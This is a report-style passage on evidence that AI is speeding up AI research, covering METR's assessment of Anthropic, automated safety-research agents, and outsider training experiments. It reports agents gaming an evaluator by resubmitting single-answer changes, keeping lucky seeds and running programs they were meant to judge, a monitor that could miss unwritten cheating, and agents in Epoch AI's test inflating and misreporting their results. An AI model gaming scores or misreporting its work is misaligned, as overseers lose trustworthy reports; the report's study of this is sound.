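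METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so the results are weak evidence of a speedup.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mostly because AI had become too popular:

- More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
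- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI.
- Participants often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

The people and tasks missing from METR's study are probably those AI helps most, so the true speedup is likely larger than METR measured. Anthropic would have the same problem if it ran a trial on its own staff, though it could make participation part of the job.

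### Three measurements for the public

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic proposed a more direct approach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things:

- how much of a company's AI R&D AI itself carries out
- how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents on the company's systems, and intervene
- how the company divides its compute

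Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to Anthropic (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). AI-driven R&D used about 12% of the company's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

If the 26% and the 12% refer to the same kind of work, Claude's projects use less than half the compute that would be proportional to their share of the work. Perhaps people still run most of the large experiments. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because one big training run would lower both compute shares.

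Six percent is still a lot of compute by outside safety researchers' standards. If half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter went to R&D, safety work would have used about $300 million worth of compute that quarter.

These measurements are more informative than a count of code, but they depend on internal records and on Anthropic's judgement of who led a project. The company therefore plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their access alone won't let the public check the figures, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

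In December Anthropic published another measure, its pretraining loss over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI had published its own a month earlier. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A falling loss shows that pretraining is improving, but not whether agents, human ideas or more compute are responsible.

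### Nine agents on a safety problem

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can do safety research, and outsiders can check much more of that work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, spring 2026) describes agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

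The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

(score with the weak teacher's labels − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

For example, suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the teacher's answers has closed 0.75 of the gap.

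Both were small open models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method closed 23% of the gap.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and could propose ideas, train models and share findings and code with the others. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only a score. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

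The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also adapted existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test.

People still picked the problem, wrote the evaluator, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, all the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. The agents also did worse when they were given a fixed sequence of steps.

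#### How the agents cheated

The agents found several ways around the evaluator that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Agents also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

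Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

Results on new tasks were a better test of the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding result was about twice the human one. The second-best method closed 75% of the gap in mathematics but made the coding model worse.

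#### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training systems. The score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had closed 0.78 of the gap on the small models, so the top method may never have been tried at full scale.

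The method relies on the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's mistakes, but on Anthropic's production data, those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences too crudely. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

Only this trial needed Anthropic's private resources: Sonnet 4's parameters, the company's comparison data and its training systems. The main experiment used open models and a public version of Claude, and Anthropic released the code, datasets and human-tuned methods for it. A university group could therefore repeat the main experiment for roughly $18,000, but couldn't test whether the results carry over to a production model at Anthropic.

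### Ten alignment failures

In August Anthropic published a follow-up that worked better at scale. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic's full report, the team chose problems with objective benchmarks partly because people could misjudge an agent's work on vaguer problems and miss its errors.

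The evaluator measured how much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score each method closed on several benchmarks. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count. Across the ten problems, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search.

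On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six human safety researchers closed 20%. The agents did better largely because they could experiment. They made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison.

A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent records, or 2.4%. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could have missed cheating that an agent did not write about.

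Anthropic then gave an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, to agents running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. In 60 hours the agents tried over 50 methods, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That method used just over 2,000 training examples, about 1/15,000 of the number Anthropic's normal procedure needs. However, the normal procedure presumably has to handle many problems outside these benchmarks, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning.

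Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, so outsiders can use it to look for fixes to open models. But they can't repeat the Opus 4.8 experiment, because the early version of the model exists only inside the company.

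## METR's assessment of AI-driven research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for merged code and staff productivity measure how much its people produce, not how fast its models improve. In August 2026 the company let METR's staff examine the pace of improvement from the inside. METR published its assessment on 5 November and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Three weeks earlier, Google had reported no significant acceleration of its own AI R&D.

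### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equal to two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

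METR called its access to Anthropic's information unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it covered: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

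*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Anyone outside the company who only follows product launches misses these models, which may already be helping to build their successors.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks on them. It did its own analysis but relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

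METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published text, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### How the capability index works

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index, like Google's, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it.

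The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests on one scale. In its simplest form, a model with capability *C* has this chance of solving a task of difficulty *D*:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*D* − *C*)).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a set of tasks solves 50% of them. A model one unit better solves 73%, and one two units better solves 88%. Both steps are one unit on the index, although the gain falls from 23 percentage points to 15. Because every benchmark has a place on the scale, researchers can estimate a model's capability without testing it on all of them.

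According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

To look for acceleration, researchers plot the scores against time, fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divide the second slope by the first. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

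### Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means they improved about as much in one year as they previously had in two. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed other parts of the analysis, in particular the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. This assumption determines how many index points a given rise in benchmark results adds, so it can make steady progress look like acceleration or hide real acceleration. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate near 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone can't establish that the pace of progress has doubled.

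When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that other companies' models improved faster than Anthropic's before October 2025. In the example above, the ratio would be 1.4 if including those models raised the earlier rate from 10 points a year to 13.6 and left the later rate at 19.

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9-fold acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend is probably the better guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warning that overfitting to benchmarks could have raised the estimate.

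Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models also made a lasting change in pace look more likely. With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then went back to its old pace. Over one year, a jump of 9 points on top of the usual 10 gives the same total as a steady rate of 19, but only the steady rate would continue into the next year.

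METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is less clear how far the result applies to messy tasks that have no clean answer to grade.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

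METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old pace and everything else 20%. METR considers its 80% estimate substantially uncertain and had no decisive evidence for it.

The reasons METR could publish for its assessment are fairly thin. It is confident that one obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, does not account for the acceleration. The interviews also suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

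But another employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026. At that point, AI was still mostly helping people do research. Some parts of model training showed early signs of more autonomous work, but AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks by themselves.

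In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was a speedup of about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had put little thought into their answers.

None of this is enough for a reader to arrive at 80%. Cotra (2026) confirms in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

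### Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR reviews the parts on automated R&D. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

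METR would probably have disagreed with the February conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended substantially on private test suites and internal monitoring. METR knew some of these from other work with Anthropic, so readers without that background had much less evidence for judging the conclusion.

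In its August report, which covered February to July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported. The company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found that rating less convincing than before because the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

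METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 for the pace of progress. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speedup as about 2 than as below 2.

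The difference matters because a factor of 2 has a special status in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models. Cotra summarises the two conditions of a threshold that the company calls dramatically accelerated progress:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

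METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by November. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

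As far as anyone can tell, the August report wasn't false, but its readers would have formed a different impression from METR's. Only someone with the private version could know how close the company's estimate was to 2.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

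This reason probably has some merit. If a particular training method or way of using agents caused much of the speedup, publishing the evidence would show competitors what to copy. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any strong evidence of acceleration, since such evidence tends to reveal where the speedup came from. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

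Even the full evidence might not resolve the question. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and left both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain.

Readers can check parts of the benchmark analysis with Epoch AI's public index, which has scores for released models from many developers. They can fit the two lines, move the dividing date to see whether the ratio holds, and try other assumptions about task difficulty. But they can't test the unreleased models, which provided much of the evidence that the acceleration was lasting, or most of Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

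Readers cannot check the 80% figure without the redacted reasons, the interviews, and records of how Anthropic's staff and research compute grew. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks too. On these points the public has to trust METR, which wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

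METR's assessment is somewhat credible. METR received no fee, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. It also published figures, such as the 1.4, that weaken its own headline finding.

### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Researchers have ideas and write the code to test them, but running the tests takes research compute. If AI makes researchers much more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more GPUs, and those GPUs account for some of the acceleration.

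The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, like Kwa's formula for coding and other work, but it divides research into labour (including work by AI) and compute.

Suppose AI makes researchers 4 times as productive. If research compute stays on its old trend, software progress becomes

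4^0.55 ≈ 2.14

times as fast. Each extra GPU is now also worth 2.14 times as much to the company as before, because there are more ideas waiting to use it. If the price of compute doesn't change, it pays to keep adding GPUs until there are as many per unit of labour as there used to be. By then research compute is also at 4 times its old trend, and progress is 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast.

Tadepalli divides the credit by comparing the exponents, which is the same as comparing the logarithms of the two factors. This attributes 55% to labour and 45% to compute. If METR's 80% includes the effect of the added compute, AI's direct share of the whole acceleration is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Compute accounts for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%.

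#### How much the compute has to grow

The 44% depends on research compute having grown as much as the theory predicts. Tadepalli infers this from the company's incentives. Here is the same example with smaller increases:

| Research compute, relative to its old trend | Software progress | AI's direct share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.14× | 80% |
| 1.5× | 2.57× | 65% |
| 2× | 2.93× | 57% |
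| 4× | 4.00× | 44% |

AI's direct share is below half only if research compute grew to more than about 2.8 times its old trend. Anthropic may not have managed that in a year, because it would have had to buy chips that other AI companies also want or take them from training and paying customers.

Tadepalli anticipates this problem, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. If compute gets more expensive as the company uses more of it, the company adds less and AI deserves more of the credit. But for labour to get 80% of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Tadepalli also finds it hard to believe that Anthropic was slow to move compute to research, because such companies think about that decision constantly.

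The exponents are uncertain too. If compute grows in full proportion, labour's share of the credit equals its exponent, so an 80% share would require an exponent of 0.8. Tadepalli considers this implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

#### Does it contradict METR?

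METR's main argument against a compute explanation doesn't rebut Tadepalli, because it concerns the growth of training compute. A company can enlarge its training runs at the usual rate while giving researchers many more GPUs for experiments. The interviews arguably support Tadepalli, since trying far more ideas than before takes more compute unless the new experiments are much smaller than the old ones. METR may have addressed research compute in the redacted material, but readers can't tell.

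Both positions could also be right, because they may answer different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to add the GPUs, so it is fair to credit AI with all the gains that followed, including those from the extra compute. But if Anthropic had kept the AI and left research compute on its old trend, progress in the example would have been 2.14 times as fast instead of 4 times.

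Anthropic might have bought some of the compute even without AI-assisted research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Anthropic's revenue, which pays for compute, has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three to four times for OpenAI. But revenue was already growing quickly before October 2025, so revenue growth explains an acceleration only if research compute began to grow faster than before.

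The objection also affects the estimate of how much AI is helping each researcher. Cotra reasons that if better software alone doubled the rate of overall progress, software would have to improve more than twice as fast, because training compute, the other source of progress, kept growing at its old rate. If software used to provide half of all progress, it would have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times and gives labour and research compute about equal weight. With research compute on its old trend, researchers would then have to be 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²) as productive.

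Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, and notes that 10 is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. But if research compute grew in proportion to labour, an initial uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough. That range is much closer to Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, although Kwa used code merged in the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models.

Tadepalli concludes that regulatory limits on research compute would slow companies down more than METR's figure suggests. Under the formula, a university lab whose researchers became 4 times as productive with AI, but whose GPU budget stayed the same, would get at most the 2.14-fold speedup.

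Anthropic could test much of the objection with data it already collects. Its September measurements included how it divides its compute, but they covered only one week, so they can't show growth. If Anthropic published its total research compute for every month since early 2024, outsiders could see whether growth sped up after October 2025 and use the actual increase in the formula.

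## Training experiments run by outsiders on public code

Outsiders can have agents run training experiments on good public training programs, without access to a company like Anthropic. Agents have improved these programs when software could score every attempt, but they have done much worse when they had to invent a new method or decide for themselves whether they had answered a research question.

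### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released a free tool called autoresearch. Karpathy (2026) describes the idea as giving an agent a small but real training setup and letting it experiment overnight. One file, which the agent may not edit, prepares the data and contains the evaluator. A second file holds the model and the training code, and the agent may change anything in it. Data Science Dojo puts this file at 630 lines, short enough for the agent to read in full. A third file contains instructions in plain English and is the only one the user needs to edit.

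The agent repeats five steps:

1. It reads the instructions and the training code.
2. It chooses a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra layer, and edits the code.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
4. It reads the score.
5. It keeps the change if the score improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

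The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Counting by bytes keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model encodes a four-byte word as a single token using 4 bits, and another splits it into two tokens using 2.2 bits each. The second model uses fewer bits per token but more bits per byte, 1.1 compared with 1 for the first.

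The fixed time limit makes any two changes comparable on the same GPU, including changes that slow down each training step. But it favours changes that improve results within five minutes, and the best settings may differ on another chip. The search is also simpler than AlphaEvolve's, since it keeps only one version of the program and can't return to a slower design that might have led to a better one.

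Karpathy used this approach on nanochat, his own public project for training small chatbots. Over about two days, an agent tried roughly 700 changes to a model with 12 layers and found about 20 that improved the score. Karpathy then tried those changes on a model with 24 layers, and the gains carried over. This retest matters more than the original scores because, with so many attempts, some changes are likely to look good by luck. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

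The gain is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand for months, but most of the changes corrected oversights. For instance, the agent added a missing multiplier in the attention code and found better settings for the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model's parameters after each step. A model with 24 layers is also tiny by commercial standards. In Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that agents had found on small models gave no measurable benefit.

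### Eighteen models on one speedrun

The best-documented outside work uses a different public program, taken from the nanoGPT speedrun, a long-running contest to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and develops open models, reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked alone on the contest's optimiser. The starting program needs 3,290 training steps and the human record is 2,600, so an agent that gets down to 2,945 has closed half the gap.

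These are some of the models' best runs:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | 811 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 292 |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 46% | 5.1 days | 713 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days | 185 |

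The choice of model made a large difference on the same code and task. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 and used over three times as many tokens, but closed less than half as much of the gap. Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, so extra time also helped.

The agent software seems to have mattered less. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, closed 52% of the gap in 3.6 days with Prime Intellect's software and 46% in 5.1 days with software from Kimi's developer. After 24 hours the two runs were almost level. These results are the best from each model, so luck could explain the smaller differences, and the setup changed while Prime Intellect was collecting them.

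None of these runs reached the human record. People have also contributed ideas to the speedrun that go deeper than better settings, such as Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21%. Counting steps also ignores how long each step takes, so a program that needs fewer steps may not finish sooner.

Experiments closer in size to a company's would cost much more. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with partners at several US universities, is turning public training projects into tasks for agents. A single run of one of its three sample tasks takes 5,815 to 20,864 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, depending on the task. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost about $12,000 to $42,000, so a lab with $200,000 a year for computing could afford 4 to 17 runs a year.

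### Epoch AI's test of invention

Owen and Bye of Epoch AI tested whether agents could develop a new training method as good as one that people had recently invented. For the comparison, they chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper.

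Each model got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour. It had to come up with a method, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results without internet access. Owen and Bye then compared its improvement with SDPO's.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

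Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores, although they had written in their notes that this would inflate the results. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also exaggerated how original their methods were. People who used such agents would therefore have to check all the agents' work.

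Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without attribution. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

The test covers only one invention, and SDPO is a demanding standard because it worked well enough to publish, while most methods people try are probably much less successful. Human researchers with the same code and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO, and their results would make the 15% easier to interpret.

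### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that most tests of automated research have a fixed score, and that agents have already beaten experts on several of them. To test work that no program can grade, they gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission.

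The agents worked on two questions. The first was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by treating traits as directions in the space of its parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full web access. The papers' authors helped set the budgets, which they thought were large enough for a substantial answer.

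The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both finished papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main mistake was to drop good ideas after weak tests. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the alarm question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly by testing them on artificially altered data. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler ones. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had about 110 hours left but never started over.

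Better feedback would probably not have been enough. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these systems found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than designing better experiments.

Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results. They withdrew claims that failed and published the code behind every figure. Agents may be more likely to cheat when asked to beat a score than when asked to write a paper, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

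Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. Sol found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that AI had written the results. The study's lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews, so that others can judge them, and the logs for the paper that is now public. The rejections were clear enough that a blind reviewer would probably have agreed, especially since both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

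### Poor judgment or missing infrastructure

Kirgis and colleagues offer good evidence that these agents did not fail for lack of compute, though a company could still argue that they lacked something else its own agents have. Both Opus 4.8 runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and the reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, not their number. More compute helped Fable 5 in the speedrun because every experiment produced a score that the agent could use to decide what to keep. Without such a score, an agent that doesn't recognise a weak experiment may use extra compute to run more weak experiments.

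Agents inside companies also fail often. OpenAI's and Google's agents failed about half of the research tasks in their companies' own tests, although they presumably had good internal tools. Outsiders set different tasks, so the results can't show how much the tools helped.

But judgment and infrastructure are hard to separate completely, because private records could make up for some of a model's poor judgment. A researcher at a large company can look up which small tests have predicted results on large models, and an agent with the same records might not have trusted a tiny dataset. Meta's kernel searches produced far fewer broken candidates when they could use past results.

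Outsiders may also have a weaker model than the company's staff. Kirgis and colleagues note that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. The same limits may have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch AI's test, though it still led the speedrun. If Anthropic's staff use a version without these limits, some of the company's advantage comes from the model rather than the systems around it.

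#### An experiment to tell them apart

The most direct test would give the same model the same research tasks under different conditions. One group of runs would use public tools and modest compute. Other groups would have more compute, access to internal tools and records, or both. Another group would keep the public setup but have an expert choose the research direction and decide when to abandon it.

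The invented success rates below show how the results could differ:

| Condition | If judgment is the main limit | If infrastructure is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools, 1,000 GPU-hours | 20% | 20% |
| Public tools, 20,000 GPU-hours | 22% | 35% |
| Internal tools, 1,000 GPU-hours | 25% | 40% |
| Internal tools, 20,000 GPU-hours | 27% | 65% |
| Public tools, 1,000 GPU-hours, expert direction | 55% | 25% |

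Parts of this design already exist. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, gives agents a research direction from the original paper's author, so a poor result can't be due to the agent's choice of question. Running the same tasks with and without that direction would measure how much the choice affects results.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and kept everything else the same. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The same method would work for comparing internal tools with public ones.

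For a fair comparison, the tasks would have to be new to the model, and the graders should not know which condition produced each result. The researchers would also need to record how much compute each agent used, since they can't measure the benefit of extra GPUs if the agent doesn't use them. A model trained on the company's internal code would have an advantage with the internal tools, so the experiment should include a model without that training.

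Cost is a serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, the researchers would need about 80 tasks in each condition. Model use cost up to $3,000 per task in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. At that rate, five conditions would cost up to $1.2 million, excluding GPUs and expert graders. Using the same tasks in every condition, or grading on a scale instead of pass or fail, would probably reduce the number of tasks needed.

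Outsiders could run the three conditions that use public tools, perhaps on a smaller scale. Only an AI company or an evaluator working inside one could run the two that use internal tools.
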